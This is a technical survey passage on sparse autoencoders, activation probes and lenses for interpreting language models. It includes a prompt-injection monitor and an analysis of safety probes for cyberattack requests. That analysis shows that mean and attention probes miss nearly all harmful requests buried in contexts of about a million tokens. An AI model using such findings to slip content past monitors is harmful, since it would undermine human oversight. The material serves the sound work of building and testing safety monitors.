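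Gao and colleagues trained an SAE with 16 million features on GPT-4 activations from 40 billion tokens, and about 7% of its features were unused. In *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024), Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic trained one with 34 million features on a middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, and about 65% were unused. Gao and colleagues also found that reconstruction error falls roughly as a power law as the dictionary grows. The number of tokens needed for convergence grew roughly as dictionary size to the power 0.6, so training a dictionary twice as large takes about three times the computation.

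Most researchers now use SAEs that someone else has trained. Llama Scope (2024) provides 256 SAEs for Llama-3.1-8B, the largest with 131,072 features. Google's Gemma Scope 2 (December 2025) covers Gemma 3 models from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. According to Google, the suite has over a trillion trained parameters and required storing about 110 petabytes of data.

### SAE features against simpler methods

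Low reconstruction error doesn't guarantee that features are useful. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025), Kantamneni and colleagues trained classifiers on SAE features and on raw activations for more than 100 datasets, including cases with few labels, noisy labels or test data that differed from the training data. The SAE features gave better results on some datasets but not consistently. In *AxBench*, Wu and colleagues (2025) found that prompting and fine-tuning steered a model's output better than SAEs did, and that the difference between two class means detected concepts better than SAEs did. Arad and colleagues (2025) replied that SAEs become competitive for steering if researchers choose features by their effect on the output.

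SAEs may still help when nobody knows what to look for. In *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders*, Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2025) concede that supervised methods may be just as good for known and measurable harms. They used SAE features to compare preferred and rejected answers in an Anthropic dataset of human preferences. Features for quotations and formal language were stronger in rejected answers. This led them to notice that rejected answers were also longer, a difference that a probe for harmful content wouldn't have revealed. Raters had often chosen a short, irrelevant answer over a detailed, harmful one.

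### How activations change along a sequence

All the SAEs above process each token separately. *Priors in Time* (Lubana, Rager et al., 2025) argues that this conflicts with the structure of language model activations. It reports three measurements on texts from the Pile with Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B.

They first measured how many dimensions the activations use at each token position. For each position, they took one activation from each of many texts, scaled it to length one and computed the participation ratio with the self-pairs removed, as Chun and colleagues do. The result, which they call intrinsic dimension, rose steadily with position but stayed nearly constant when they shuffled the positions within each text. They conclude that a model needs more concepts to represent a token as the context grows.

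The measurement doesn't fully support that conclusion, because the calculation doesn't subtract the mean activation. If the average cosine similarity between texts is $c$, the estimate for a large sample cannot exceed $1/c^2$. A fall in $c$ from 0.2 to 0.1 raises this limit from 25 to 100. Part of the rise in the estimate could therefore come from texts becoming less alike on average as they continue, without any new directions of variation.

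Next, they measured the cosine similarity between each token and the tokens 5 to 20 positions earlier. These similarities changed with position in the text. Cagnetta and Acevedo's correlation function $c(\tau)$ depends only on the distance between tokens, so both it and any effective sample size computed from it are averages over positions.

Finally, they projected each activation onto the subspace spanned by the activations before it. A context of 500 tokens explained up to 80% of the variance. A random 500-dimensional subspace would already explain 22% at Gemma's width of 2,304 and 12% at Llama's width of 4,096. Activations from an unrelated document would presumably explain more, because different texts share many high-variance directions. A fair baseline is therefore the variance explained by 500 tokens from another document, and only the variance explained beyond that is specific to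 the context.

### An objective that treats tokens as independent

Lubana and colleagues then derive what an SAE assumes about sequences. Minimising squared error plus a penalty is equivalent to finding the most probable features given the activations, if the penalty is the negative logarithm of a prior probability. Let $R(z_t)$ be the penalty for token $t$ and $g(z_t)$ its contribution to the sparsity constraint, with weights $\lambda$ and $\tilde\lambda$. The prior for a sequence of $T$ tokens is then

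$$P(z_1,\dots,z_T) \propto \exp\Bigl(-\sum_{t=1}^{T}\bigl[\lambda R(z_t)+\tilde\lambda g(z_t)\bigr]\Bigr) = \prod_{t=1}^{T}\exp\bigl(-\lambda R(z_t)-\tilde\lambda g(z_t)\bigr).$$

Each sparsity rule in the table fits this form. ReLU and JumpReLU have a penalty for each token and no constraint. For TopK, $g$ is the squared difference between the number of active features and $K$. For BatchTopK, $g$ is the unsquared difference divided by $T$. The sum over tokens becomes a product of identical factors, so tokens are independent and identically distributed under the prior. The prior therefore gives the number of active features the same distribution at every position, although the measured dimension rises.

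Only TopK enforces a constant number of active features. Under the other rules, later tokens can have more active features if this lowers the error enough, because data can outweigh a prior.

The same limitation follows more simply from the loss, which is a sum over tokens and so doesn't depend on the order in which the SAE sees them. Suppose one SAE has features that stay active for a paragraph and another has features that switch on and off at every word. If both reconstruct each token equally well with the same number of features, they have the same loss, so nothing in training favours the persistent features.

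### A budget below the local dimension

Suppose the activations near a point $x$ lie on a smooth surface of dimension $D$, and the SAE can use $K$ features per token. Lubana and colleagues prove that if $K < D$ and the reconstruction error is low, the set of active features must change within any small neighbourhood of $x$. If the same $K$ features were active throughout the neighbourhood, all reconstructions would lie in a flat region of at most $K$ dimensions. That region cannot cover a surface of dimension $D$, so the error would be high somewhere.

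For example, suppose activations fill a two-dimensional disc centred on the decoder bias, and the SAE can use only one feature per token. Each feature then covers one ray from the centre. With 18 evenly spaced rays, the average squared error is about 1% of the squared distance from the centre. If the SAE could use two features per token, four would describe the disc exactly, two for each axis. With only one per token, it uses 18 features to approximate two coordinates, and neighbouring points on either side of a boundary between features have no feature in common. Lubana and colleagues suggest that this helps explain *feature splitting*, in which one concept breaks up into many narrow features.

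The theorem doesn't show how common this is in practice. It assumes low error, but the BatchTopK SAE that Luo and colleagues trained on Gemma-2-2B with $K = 20$ left 27% of the variance unexplained. An SAE can leave some local dimensions out of the reconstruction instead of switching features. The rise with token position is also in the linear spread of activations across texts, while the theorem is about local dimension. Nearest-neighbour estimates put local dimension in the tens, close to common budgets of 20 to 64, but they tend to be too low.

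### Temporal Feature Analysis

Lubana and colleagues propose a method called *Temporal Feature Analysis* (TFA), which splits each activation into a part that the context can supply and a new part. Both use the same dictionary $D$, here a $d \times F$ matrix:

$$z_{p,t} = \text{Attention}\bigl(\phi(D^{\mathsf T}x_t);\; \phi(D^{\mathsf T}x_1),\dots,\phi(D^{\mathsf T}x_{t-1})\bigr), \qquad z_{n,t} = \sigma\bigl(D^{\mathsf T}(x_t - D z_{p,t})\bigr).$$

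Here $\phi$ is a ReLU. An attention layer compares the current token with all earlier ones and takes a weighted average of their codes, which gives the predictable code $z_p$. An ordinary TopK or BatchTopK SAE encodes what remains as the new code $z_n$. Training minimises $\lVert x_t - D(z_{p,t}+z_{n,t})\rVert^2$ and imposes sparsity only on $z_n$. The method still assumes that the new codes are independent over time, as Lubana and colleagues acknowledge.

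The name "predictable" is slightly misleading because the attention layer uses $x_t$ to choose among earlier tokens. $z_p$ is therefore what can be reconstructed from those tokens once $x_t$ is known, rather than forecast from them alone.

TFA and ordinary SAEs were trained on a billion activations from the middle of Gemma-2-2B. TFA explained 73% of the variance on stories, 79% on web text and 75% on code, each within one percentage point of the BatchTopK SAE. The predictable part made up 74–81% of the length of TFA's reconstruction but explained only 11–17% of the variance by itself, compared with 64–66% for the new part. Much of that length probably comes from the average activation, which is the same for every token and so contributes no variance.

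The two parts separate slow changes from fast ones. Lubana and colleagues used a Fourier transform to split a story's activations into slowly and quickly changing components with roughly equal energy, then used CKA to compare each component with the learned codes.

| Code | CKA with slow component | CKA with fast component |
|---|---|---|
| TFA, predictable part | 0.75 | 0.18 |
| TFA, new part | 0.19 | 0.75 |
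| BatchTopK SAE | 0.35 | 0.54 |

In 50 short stories written by GPT-5, predictable codes were much more similar within an event than between events, while ordinary SAE codes had little similarity in either case. Another test used sentences such as "The old man the boat", in which "man" is a verb. Clustering the predictable codes grouped the words by the correct reading, while clustering the SAE codes grouped them by the misleading one.

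In the most demanding test, the model read a 500-token random walk between neighbouring words on a 3 × 3 grid of nine words. The grid was new to the model, so it had to infer the layout from the walk. A PCA of the predictable codes clearly recovered the grid, while SAE codes recovered it only partly. An intervention then replaced the final token's coordinates with those of a different word on the grid. With the predictable code, this changed the model's next-word predictions as the grid implied for four of the nine words; with ordinary SAEs, it did so for none.

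The results on stories are less surprising given that $z_p$ is a weighted average of earlier codes, which changes slowly whatever the codes represent. The comparison SAEs did not average their codes. Comparing TFA with a running average of ordinary SAE features would show how much its learned attention adds.

Training can also fail. The new part sometimes produced the whole reconstruction, and often did in Llama models, until the researchers switched from TopK to BatchTopK. At layer 26 of Llama-3.1-8B, about 81% of the way through the model, the predictable part never became dominant. The researchers suggest that late layers may discard context that is no longer useful, in which case the assumptions of ordinary SAEs would suit those layers better.

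TFA also needs a lot of compute and memory for large dictionaries, because its attention layer works on vectors of length $F$. Its four square matrices have 1.07 billion weights at 16,384 features and would have 69 billion at 131,072. Lubana and colleagues report similar reconstruction with a low-rank attention layer, which would need far less compute and memory.

### Temporal SAEs

Bhalla and colleagues keep an ordinary encoder and change only the training loss. Their *Temporal SAE* reserves 20% of the features for high-level information, such as the topic, and leaves the rest for low-level information, such as the part of speech. The method assumes that high-level information stays nearly constant within a sequence and that the high-level features alone can approximately reconstruct the activation.

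With the subscript $H$ for the high-level features, the reconstruction loss is

$$\mathcal L_{\text{rec}} = \lVert x_t - W_H z_{H,t} - b\rVert^2 + \lVert x_t - W z_t - b\rVert^2 .$$

The first term makes the high-level features reconstruct as much as they can without help, and the second lets all features work together. This nested arrangement comes from an earlier design called the Matryoshka SAE. The new element is a contrastive loss on pairs of neighbouring tokens. For a batch of $B$ pairs and cosine similarity $s$, half of it is

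$$-\frac1B\sum_{i=1}^{B}\log\frac{\exp s\bigl(z_{H,t}^{(i)},\,z_{H,t-1}^{(i)}\bigr)}{\sum_{j=1}^{B}\exp s\bigl(z_{H,t}^{(i)},\,z_{H,t-1}^{(j)}\bigr)},$$

and the other half swaps the roles of the two tokens. The loss falls when a token's high-level features resemble those of its neighbour more than those of tokens from other pairs. Smoothness alone is not enough. If the high-level features were identical for all tokens, each half would equal $\log B$, the same as guessing. The best possible value is about $\log B - 1$, and reaching it requires features that match within pairs and differ completely between pairs. Since most other pairs come from other documents, the loss rewards features that identify the document.

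Bhalla and colleagues tested SAEs with 16,000 features and $K = 20$ on Pythia-160M and Gemma-2-2B. The Temporal SAE explained 94% of the variance in Pythia and 75% in Gemma, one percentage point less than BatchTopK in both. Probes on its features predicted the subject of an exam question, and which question a token came from, much better than probes on the other SAEs' features, and predicted the part of speech about as well.

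In Pythia, replacing the contrastive loss with a simple penalty on changes between neighbouring tokens lowered accuracy by 0.07 for the subject and 0.10 for the question. Pairing each token with a random earlier token instead of its neighbour raised accuracy by 0.11 for the question but lowered it by 0.10 for the part of speech. The choice of pairs therefore largely determines which kind of information the features capture.

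They also steered Gemma with 30 different features. The Temporal SAE had a better trade-off than the other SAEs between producing the intended content and keeping the text coherent. At high steering strength, ordinary SAE features often made the model repeat single words. The comparison did not include prompting, the strongest method in *AxBench*.

The fixed division into high-level and low-level features may be the weakest part of Temporal SAEs. Luo and colleagues trained their own and found no clear difference in how long the two groups of features persisted. In Pythia, the high-level features changed more abruptly than the low-level ones, the opposite of what Bhalla and colleagues had found.

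### Persistent SAEs

Luo and colleagues first asked whether ordinary SAE features already persist. Let $p_j^{(t)}$ be the projection of the activation at token $t$ onto the direction of feature $j$. They define persistence after $\tau$ tokens as

$$R_j(\tau) = \frac{\mathbb E\bigl[p_j^{(t+\tau)} \mid j \text{ active at } t\bigr] - \mathbb E\bigl[p_j^{(t)}\bigr]}{\mathbb E\bigl[p_j^{(t)} \mid j \text{ active at } t\bigr] - \mathbb E\bigl[p_j^{(t)}\bigr]} .$$

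$R_j$ is 1 if the projection on feature $j$ is still fully raised after $\tau$ tokens and 0 if it has returned to its average. In natural documents, $R_j$ fell roughly as $\tau^{-0.32}$, which leaves 14% of the one-token value after 512 tokens. In sequences of sentences from different documents, it fell roughly as $\tau^{-0.9}$, which leaves less than 0.5%. Persistence also varied widely between features.

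Their *Persistent SAE* gives each feature its own memory. A BatchTopK encoder computes a sparse activation $a_j^{(t)}$ for each token, and the decoder reads a running average of it:

$$h_j^{(t)} = \lambda_j h_j^{(t-1)} + (1-\lambda_j)\,a_j^{(t)}, \qquad \hat x^{(t)} = W_{\text{dec}}\,h^{(t)} + b_{\text{dec}}.$$

The coefficient $\lambda_j$, which is always below 0.999, is learned together with the other weights. This adds one parameter per feature, for a total of 16,384 in the experiments. The method doesn't require dividing features into slow and fast ones, but it assumes that each feature fades at a constant rate and never influences another feature's memory.

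Training needs unbroken sequences, here 256 tokens long, so a batch of about 2,048 tokens comes from eight sequences. If tokens in the same sequence have a correlation of $\rho = 0.05$, the batch has an effective sample size of about 150.

Luo and colleagues trained all the methods on 500 million tokens with 16,384 features. The table gives their results for Gemma-2-2B.

| Method | Variance explained | Using only the 20 largest entries | Non-zero entries in the decoder's input | Parameters |
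|---|---|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK | 72.9% | 71.7% | 20 | 75.5 million |
| Matryoshka | 70.7% | 69.4% | 20 | 75.5 million |
| Temporal SAE | 70.2% | 68.1% | 20 | 75.5 million |
| TFA | 62.3% | 29.4% | 3,678 | 1,112 million |
| Persistent SAE | 72.5% | 68.9% | 560 | 75.5 million |

The Persistent SAE matches BatchTopK only because its decoder uses many small values left over from earlier tokens. When each uses 20 entries, the Persistent SAE is almost three points behind. TFA is over ten points behind, although Lubana and colleagues found no loss. Lubana and colleagues trained on twice as many tokens, which TFA may well need because it has 15 times as many parameters. Luo and colleagues were also testing a method that competes with TFA.

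The learned timescales are short. The half-life of a feature's memory is $\ln 2/(-\ln\lambda_j)$ tokens. In Pythia-160M, the median coefficient is 0.125 and the 95th percentile is 0.445, so at least 95% of features lose half their memory in less than one token. Among the slow features that Luo and colleagues list as examples for Gemma, the highest coefficient is 0.918, which gives a half-life of about eight tokens. The update rule probably explains these short timescales, because a feature with $\lambda_j = 0.9$ reaches only 10% of its full strength on the first token where it is active, which increases the reconstruction error there.

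This affects how to interpret Luo and colleagues' main application, a monitor for *prompt injection*, in which an attacker hides instructions in a document that an AI agent reads. They trained a probe on the state at the end of the document and applied it up to 350 tokens later. Features in the slowest 1% retained the signal better than fast features or ordinary SAE features. But with a coefficient of 0.918, only 1.4% of a memory remains after 50 tokens and practically nothing after 350. Unless some coefficients are much closer to the limit, the signal must last because the same features repeatedly reactivate. Luo and colleagues mention both this possibility and carried memory. If the features do reactivate, the language model retains the information about the injection, and the SAE represents it with the same features each time.

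### The case for ordinary SAEs

Defenders of ordinary SAEs can accept the proof by Lubana and colleagues but deny that it matters in practice. A prior that treats tokens as independent doesn't make the learned features independent across tokens. If the activations of a paragraph share a topic, a topic feature lowers the error at every token, so it can be active throughout. Luo and colleagues measured persistence in BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs, which shows that the directions these methods learn carry lasting signals.

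Such SAEs also appear to leave little information from earlier tokens unused, at least for the simplest kind of memory. Luo and colleagues multiplied each feature's earlier activation by a fitted weight and added it to the reconstruction of a later token. With activations from one token earlier, this removed at most 0.9% of the remaining error in Pythia and 0.4% in Gemma. A more flexible use of context could reduce the error further.

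Researchers can also add memory after training. Luo and colleagues took an ordinary BatchTopK SAE for Gemma and replaced each feature with its running average, using a coefficient of 0.9 for every feature. They then trained probes to identify the current subject in texts spliced from different exam subjects. The table gives the area under the ROC curve, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

| Features | 1% of features | 10% of features | All features |
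|---|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK, chosen at random | 0.52 | 0.62 | 0.79 |
| BatchTopK with running average, chosen at random | 0.64 | 0.78 | 0.91 |
| Persistent SAE, slowest first | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.83 |

When the probe can use all features, the running average is clearly better than the Persistent SAE. The averaged features explain at most 33% of the variance in the activations, but that doesn't matter if the researcher reconstructs the activations from the original features and uses the averages only for the probe. The Persistent SAE's advantage is that it concentrates the subject information in a small set of features and identifies them without labels.

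Ordinary SAE features are also simpler to work with. Each depends on a single activation, so a researcher can compute it for any token without running the rest of the document through the SAE and trace it to one place in the text. A Persistent SAE's state may reflect a word several tokens back, and a TFA code can depend on the entire context. However, a dominant PC1 makes the most important features unstable in ordinary SAEs too.

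TFA's partial success in the grid experiment is the strongest evidence for a temporal method, because smoothness alone doesn't make an intervention change the model's predictions in the right way. Repeating that intervention with running averages of ordinary SAE features would test whether learned attention is necessary.

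## Reading a property out of a long sequence with probes and lenses

A researcher who knows which property to look for, and has labelled examples, can train a probe instead of a sparse autoencoder. The probe produces one score per token, so for a long document the researcher has to combine as many as a million scores into one answer.

### Fewer labels than dimensions

A linear probe computes the score $s = w^{\mathsf T}x + b$ for an activation $x$ and predicts that the property is present if $s$ is positive. Logistic regression finds $w$ and $b$ by minimising

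$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log\bigl(1+e^{-y_i(w^{\mathsf T}x_i+b)}\bigr)+\frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert w\rVert^2,$$

where $y_i$ is $+1$ for examples with the property and $-1$ for the others.

With few labels, the probe needs the penalty $\lambda$. A hyperplane in $d$ dimensions can separate any $d+1$ points in general position, whatever their labels. With 2,000 labelled documents and a width of 4,096, a probe can therefore reach 100% training accuracy even if the labels are random. Without the penalty, its weights would also grow without limit during training, because doubling a $w$ that already separates the classes always lowers the loss.

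The effect of the penalty is easiest to see in *ridge regression*, which uses squared error instead of the logistic loss. For centred data and a penalty of $\lambda\lVert w\rVert^2$, the fitted weight along the $i$-th principal component is multiplied by $s_i^2/(s_i^2+\lambda)$, where $s_i$ is the corresponding singular value of the data matrix. With 2,000 examples and $\lambda = 2{,}000$, a direction with variance 100 keeps 99% of its weight, one with variance 1 keeps half, and one with variance 0.01 keeps 1%. This is usually helpful, since a small sample gives little information about weak directions. But if PC1 holds 99% of the variance and the researcher sets $\lambda$ in proportion to the total variance, the weights along all other directions shrink to almost nothing. It is safer to try values of $\lambda$ over several orders of magnitude and choose by accuracy on whole held-out documents.

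Ridge regression has two equivalent solutions,

$$w = X^{\mathsf T}(XX^{\mathsf T}+\lambda I)^{-1}y = (X^{\mathsf T}X+\lambda I)^{-1}X^{\mathsf T}y .$$

The first form of the ridge solution inverts an $n \times n$ matrix, so it suits a small dataset, such as 2,000 documents. The second form suits millions of labelled tokens, because it needs only the streaming covariance and one extra vector, $X^{\mathsf T}y$, for each property. One pass over the text is therefore enough to fit probes for hundreds of properties at any value of $\lambda$.

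### Control tasks, and properties the model may not use

A probe that finds nouns with high accuracy may only have memorised which words are usually nouns. Hewitt and Liang introduced *control tasks* in 2019 to test for this. The researcher gives every word in the vocabulary a random label, trains the same kind of probe to predict these labels, and subtracts this probe's accuracy from the original probe's. A small difference means that memorising words could explain most of the result.

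Even a linear probe can memorise labels easily when activations are wide. In activations of width $d$, a hyperplane can realise half of all possible labellings of $2(d+1)$ points. At a width of 4,096, that is about 8,200 words if each word has one vector. The 8,200 most frequent words make up most of an ordinary English text.

For labels that apply to a whole document, a better control is a classifier trained only on which words occur. McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, used such a classifier to remove training examples whose labels could be guessed from words like "minor" or "trivial". Some shortcuts remained. Their probe flagged a harmless question about fetching a food delivery through emergency exit doors as high-stakes, but stopped flagging it when they deleted the word "emergency".

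Even a probe that passes these controls shows only that the property is readable. Sentence length, for example, was readable even in the untrained network that Feghhi and colleagues tested. To test whether the model uses the property, a researcher has to remove the direction $w$ from the activations while the model runs and compare the change in output with the change from removing a random direction of similar variance. If the output doesn't change, the model either doesn't use the property or also represents it in other directions.

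### Rules for combining token scores

Let $s_t$ be the score of token $t$ in a sequence of $T$ tokens. The table gives the usual ways to combine the scores.

| Rule | Score for the sequence |
|---|---|
| Mean | $\frac1T\sum_t s_t$ |
| Last token | $s_T$ |
| Maximum | $\max_t s_t$ |
| Maximum of rolling means, window $L$ | $\max_i \frac1L\sum_{t=i}^{i+L-1}s_t$ |
| Softmax, temperature $\phi$ | $\sum_t e^{s_t/\phi}s_t \,/\, \sum_t e^{s_t/\phi}$ |
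| Attention | $\sum_t e^{q^{\mathsf T}x_t}\,v^{\mathsf T}x_t \,/\, \sum_t e^{q^{\mathsf T}x_t}$ |
| MultiMax, $H$ heads | $\sum_{h=1}^{H}\max_t v_h^{\mathsf T}y_t$ |

For a linear probe, averaging the token scores gives the same result as mean-pooling the activations before probing. An attention probe learns a vector $v$ that scores the tokens and a vector $q$ that sets how much each token counts. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) introduced MultiMax, in which $y_t$ is the output of a small neural network applied to $x_t$, and each head contributes only its highest-scoring token.

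None of these rules requires storing every score. An attention probe can keep a running numerator and denominator for each head, and a rolling mean needs only the last $L$ scores.

### A short passage in 100,000 tokens

Suppose background tokens have independent scores with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and 20 consecutive tokens in a context of 100,000 each score 5.

The mean is $20 \times 5/100{,}000 = 0.001$. Its own noise is $1/\sqrt{100{,}000} \approx 0.003$, so the passage is invisible.

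Taking the maximum compares the passage's highest score with the largest of nearly 100,000 background scores. The expected value of that largest background score is at most $\sqrt{2\ln 100{,}000} \approx 4.8$, and a more exact calculation gives about 4.4. A score of 5 is only slightly higher, and about 3% of clean documents contain a score above 5 by chance, rising to about 25% at a million tokens. If the passage's scores also vary with standard deviation 1, the largest of the 20 is about 6.9, and the maximum works well. But if they average 2 instead of 5, the largest is about 3.9, which is below the expected background maximum.

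A rolling mean over 20 tokens reduces the noise to $1/\sqrt{20} \approx 0.22$. The largest background value is then at most about $0.22 \times 4.8 \approx 1.1$ on average, so a passage that averages 5, or even 2, is easy to detect. The window length doesn't have to be exact. A 10-token window gives 5 for the stronger passage against 1.5 for the background, and a 40-token window gives 2.5 against 0.76.

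Attention weights add up to 1, so a long background can dilute the weight on the passage. If $q$ gives each passage token $e^5 \approx 148$ times the weight of a background token, the passage gets 75% of the total weight in a context of 1,000 tokens but only 3% in one of 100,000. The score falls from about 3.8 to 0.14, so a threshold chosen on short texts would miss the passage.

The tokens of a real document also share an offset. If this offset accounts for 5% of the variance, the noise in the mean rises from 0.003 to 0.22. The offset shifts the rolling mean by about 0.22 from one document to the next too, but this matters much less against a signal of 2 or 5.

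### High-stakes conversations of up to 4,000 tokens

McKenzie and colleagues trained probes to detect conversations in which a language model's output could have serious consequences, such as medical advice. The probes read the residual stream at layer 31 of 80 in Llama-3.3-70B. GPT-4o wrote all the training examples. The six test datasets included medical dialogues, mental health posts and conversations with tool use. GPT-4o also labelled these, with manual checks on a subset.

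Attention, softmax and mean probes did best, and probes that used only the last token did consistently poorly. The best probes had an average area under the ROC curve above 0.91. Probes that used the maximum over tokens, or the maximum of rolling means over 40 tokens, came close to the best probes on only one dataset, which was medical. McKenzie and colleagues suggest that the stakes of a conversation usually depend on all of it, while a few words may be enough to determine the stakes in the medical texts. With little training data, the mean probe was the strongest, and the attention and softmax probes needed more examples to overtake it.

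The probes performed about as well as language-model classifiers with 8 to 12 billion parameters, with roughly a millionth of the computation. An attention probe takes $2 \times 8{,}192 = 16{,}384$ operations per token, compared with about 16 billion for an 8-billion-parameter classifier. This comparison assumes that the 70-billion-parameter model is running anyway, so obtaining its activations takes no extra computation.

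The probe saves more computation on longer sequences, because the classifier's attention compares every token with all earlier ones. McKenzie and colleagues estimate that Llama-3.3-70B uses $1.4\times10^{11}S + 1.3\times10^{6}S^2$ operations to process $S$ tokens. At 4,000 tokens the second term adds 4%, and they leave it out. At a million tokens it would be about nine times the first, and the classifier would use around 90 million times as many operations as the probe.

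Detection at strict thresholds was weaker than average ranking performance suggests. When the threshold allowed false alarms on 1% of low-stakes conversations, the best probe detected 43% of high-stakes ones, and the best language-model classifier detected 55%. Adding labelled examples from the target datasets improved the probes considerably, with gains starting at as few as 32 examples. With enough examples, the probes outperformed the prompted Llama-3.3-70B, although the team didn't give the fine-tuned classifiers the same examples.

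The results of this study favoured averaging rules, but its inputs never exceeded 4,000 tokens, so this finding does not carry over to long contexts. Dilution occurred even in single sentences, where putting a harmful request after a request for a travel itinerary could lower the score.

### Training on short inputs, testing on a million tokens

Kramár and colleagues trained probes on a middle layer of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect requests for help with cyberattacks, then tested them on long contexts. The roughly 3,200 training examples included no long contexts. For the long attack tests, they placed a harmful request before, after or within large amounts of code. The long harmless inputs averaged more than 900,000 tokens.

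Their preferred design, the *rolling attention probe*, computes an attention-weighted average within each window of 10 tokens and takes the maximum over windows. They also searched through about 2,500 probe designs using AlphaEvolve, a system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program to improve its score.

| Classifier | Missed attacks, short | Missed attacks, long | False alarms, long | Weighted error |
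|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, mean | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% | 6.2% |
| Linear, maximum of moving average | 11.4% | 1.7% | 13.6% | 8.6% |
| Attention | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% | 3.5% |
| MultiMax | 15.3% | 0.4% | 7.8% | 5.4% |
| Rolling attention | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% | 2.6% |
| AlphaEvolve | 9.7% | 4.8% | 1.7% | 2.5% |
| Attention, also trained on long inputs | 9.4% | 1.3% | 1.2% | 2.4% |
| Prompted Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8.6% | 6.1% | 0.7% | 2.0% |

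The moving average in the second row gives each new token half the weight and everything before it the other half, so it covers only a few tokens.

The errors match those in the worked example. The mean and attention probes, which work on short inputs, miss nearly all attacks in long ones. Rules based on the maximum find the attacks but raise false alarms, because the largest of a million background scores is higher than the largest of a thousand. Each added head is another chance for a false alarm, and a MultiMax probe with 20 heads flagged 82% of long harmless inputs. The team chose all thresholds on a separate validation set, so some of these false alarms might disappear if the threshold were set on long documents.

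Training on long inputs fixed the attention probe but took 22 times the resources. The activations of inputs with up to a million tokens do not all fit in accelerator memory at once, so the program had to keep moving them in and out. The rolling attention and AlphaEvolve probes came close to matching the attention probe trained on long inputs, without training on long inputs themselves.

Kramár and colleagues could not tell which of their best designs is better. They trained each design from 100 random starts and kept the run with the lowest validation error. When they resampled these runs, rolling attention beat the AlphaEvolve design 51% of the time. Removing attacks that also occurred in the training data left at most 436 long attacks, so a miss rate of 3% has a standard error of at least 0.8 percentage points.

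The ranking also depends on the weights in the last column. A false alarm on an everyday request counts ten times as much as a missed attack, so the mean probe can miss 99% of long attacks and still have a lower weighted error than the moving average. Other weights would suit a monitor whose alarms only trigger a second check.

The linear probes might have performed better with different training settings. On nine public datasets, the team's linear probe had a median area under the ROC curve of 0.81, while ordinary logistic regression from earlier work reached 0.95. The team attributes this gap to training settings tuned for larger probes. The settings could explain some of the linear probes' errors on short inputs, but they are unlikely to explain the jump from 14% to 99%. On the same datasets, where training and test inputs come from the same source, the plain attention probe did as well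 as any other design (0.98).

The probes cost less than a ten-thousandth as much as the language-model classifiers. One rolling attention variant had a weighted error of 2.5%, higher than Gemini 2.5 Flash (2.0%) and Pro (2.2%) and lower only than the small Flash-Lite model (3.7%). Kramár and colleagues nevertheless write that this variant outperforms all the language-model classifiers.

In a *cascade*, the probe decides alone when its score is very low or very high, and passes the rest to the language model. Sending 8% of inputs to Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a lower error than either classifier alone, though with wide error bars. The team estimates that a cascade that beats Flash costs about a fiftieth as much as running Flash on every input. McKenzie and colleagues found a similar benefit when they combined a probe with a fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B that read only the 40% of conversations the probe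 was least certain about. The combination performed as well as the Llama model did alone on all the conversations.

### From the logit lens to trained lenses

Unlike a probe, which needs labels for each property, a *lens* needs no labels because it translates an intermediate activation into the prediction it would produce at the output.

The last step of a language model normalises the final state and multiplies it by the *unembedding* matrix $W_U$, which has one row per vocabulary entry. The *logit lens*, which the pseudonymous researcher nostalgebraist described in 2020, applies this step to an earlier state $h$:

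$$Q = \operatorname{softmax}\bigl(W_U\,\eta(h)\bigr),$$

where $\eta$ is the model's final normalisation. This can work because every layer adds to the same residual stream, so an early state is already part of the final sum. It can also fail badly, since nothing forces early layers to write in the coordinates that the output step reads.

The *tuned lens* of Belrose and colleagues (2023) corrects for this with a learned affine map, or *translator*, for each layer:

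$$Q = \operatorname{softmax}\bigl(W_U\,\eta(Ah+b)\bigr).$$

Training adjusts $A$ and $b$ to bring $Q$ close to the model's own final prediction $P$, as measured by the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\Vert\,Q)=\sum_{v} P(v)\log\frac{P(v)}{Q(v)},$$

which sums over the whole vocabulary and is zero only if the two distributions are equal.

A trained lens is fitted to match the model's final prediction, so if a linear map can predict the answer from clues in a state, the lens may show that answer at a layer where the model has not yet computed it. Gurnee and colleagues raised this concern in 2026 and proposed the *Jacobian lens*, which instead decodes how small changes in the state affect the output on average.

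Lens outputs are much larger than activations. Llama 3 has a vocabulary of 128,256 entries, so storing the lens predictions at 16 bits for all 32 layers and 20.48 million tokens of the running example would take 168 TB. Computing them would take about twice as many multiplications as running the model. Researchers working with long documents therefore need to keep only the top few predictions per token or apply the lens only to selected positions.

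### OmniLens: thin matrices and a partial vocabulary

A full translator has $d^2$ weights. For the 482 hookpoints that Pettyjohn and colleagues covered in LLaMA-3.3-70B, with a width of 8,192, full translators would have 32 billion weights, and the weights, gradients and optimiser would take up 388 GB. Their method, *OmniLens*, replaces each full matrix with

$$A = I + \frac{\alpha}{r}\,B_1B_2,$$

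where $B_1$ is $d \times r$, $B_2$ is $r \times d$ and $\alpha$ is a fixed scale. With rank $r = 64$, the two thin matrices have $2 \times 8{,}192 \times 64 \approx 1.05$ million weights, or 1.6% of the 67 million in a full matrix. All 482 lenses together have 509 million parameters and need 6.1 GB.

Pettyjohn and colleagues compared low-rank and full lenses in GPT-2 Small, where full translators are practical. The average divergence from the model's final prediction was 0.543 with full translators and 0.600 with rank-64 translators. The rank-64 and full lenses chose the same most likely token 89% of the time at the last layer, 57% at the first and 70% on average over all layers. At rank 8, the average agreement fell to 57%.

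The full translators are not close to low rank. Truncating a trained translator to rank 64 raised the last-layer divergence by 54%, whereas training at rank 64 from the start kept it within 7%. A translator only has to work on activations that occur, and training can find a low-rank matrix that does.

GPT-2 Small is only 768 wide, however, so a rank-64 translator keeps 17% of the weights of a full one, ten times the share it keeps in the 70-billion-parameter model, which is 8,192 wide. The team could not train full translators for the larger model, so they could not measure how much accuracy the much tighter restriction loses there.

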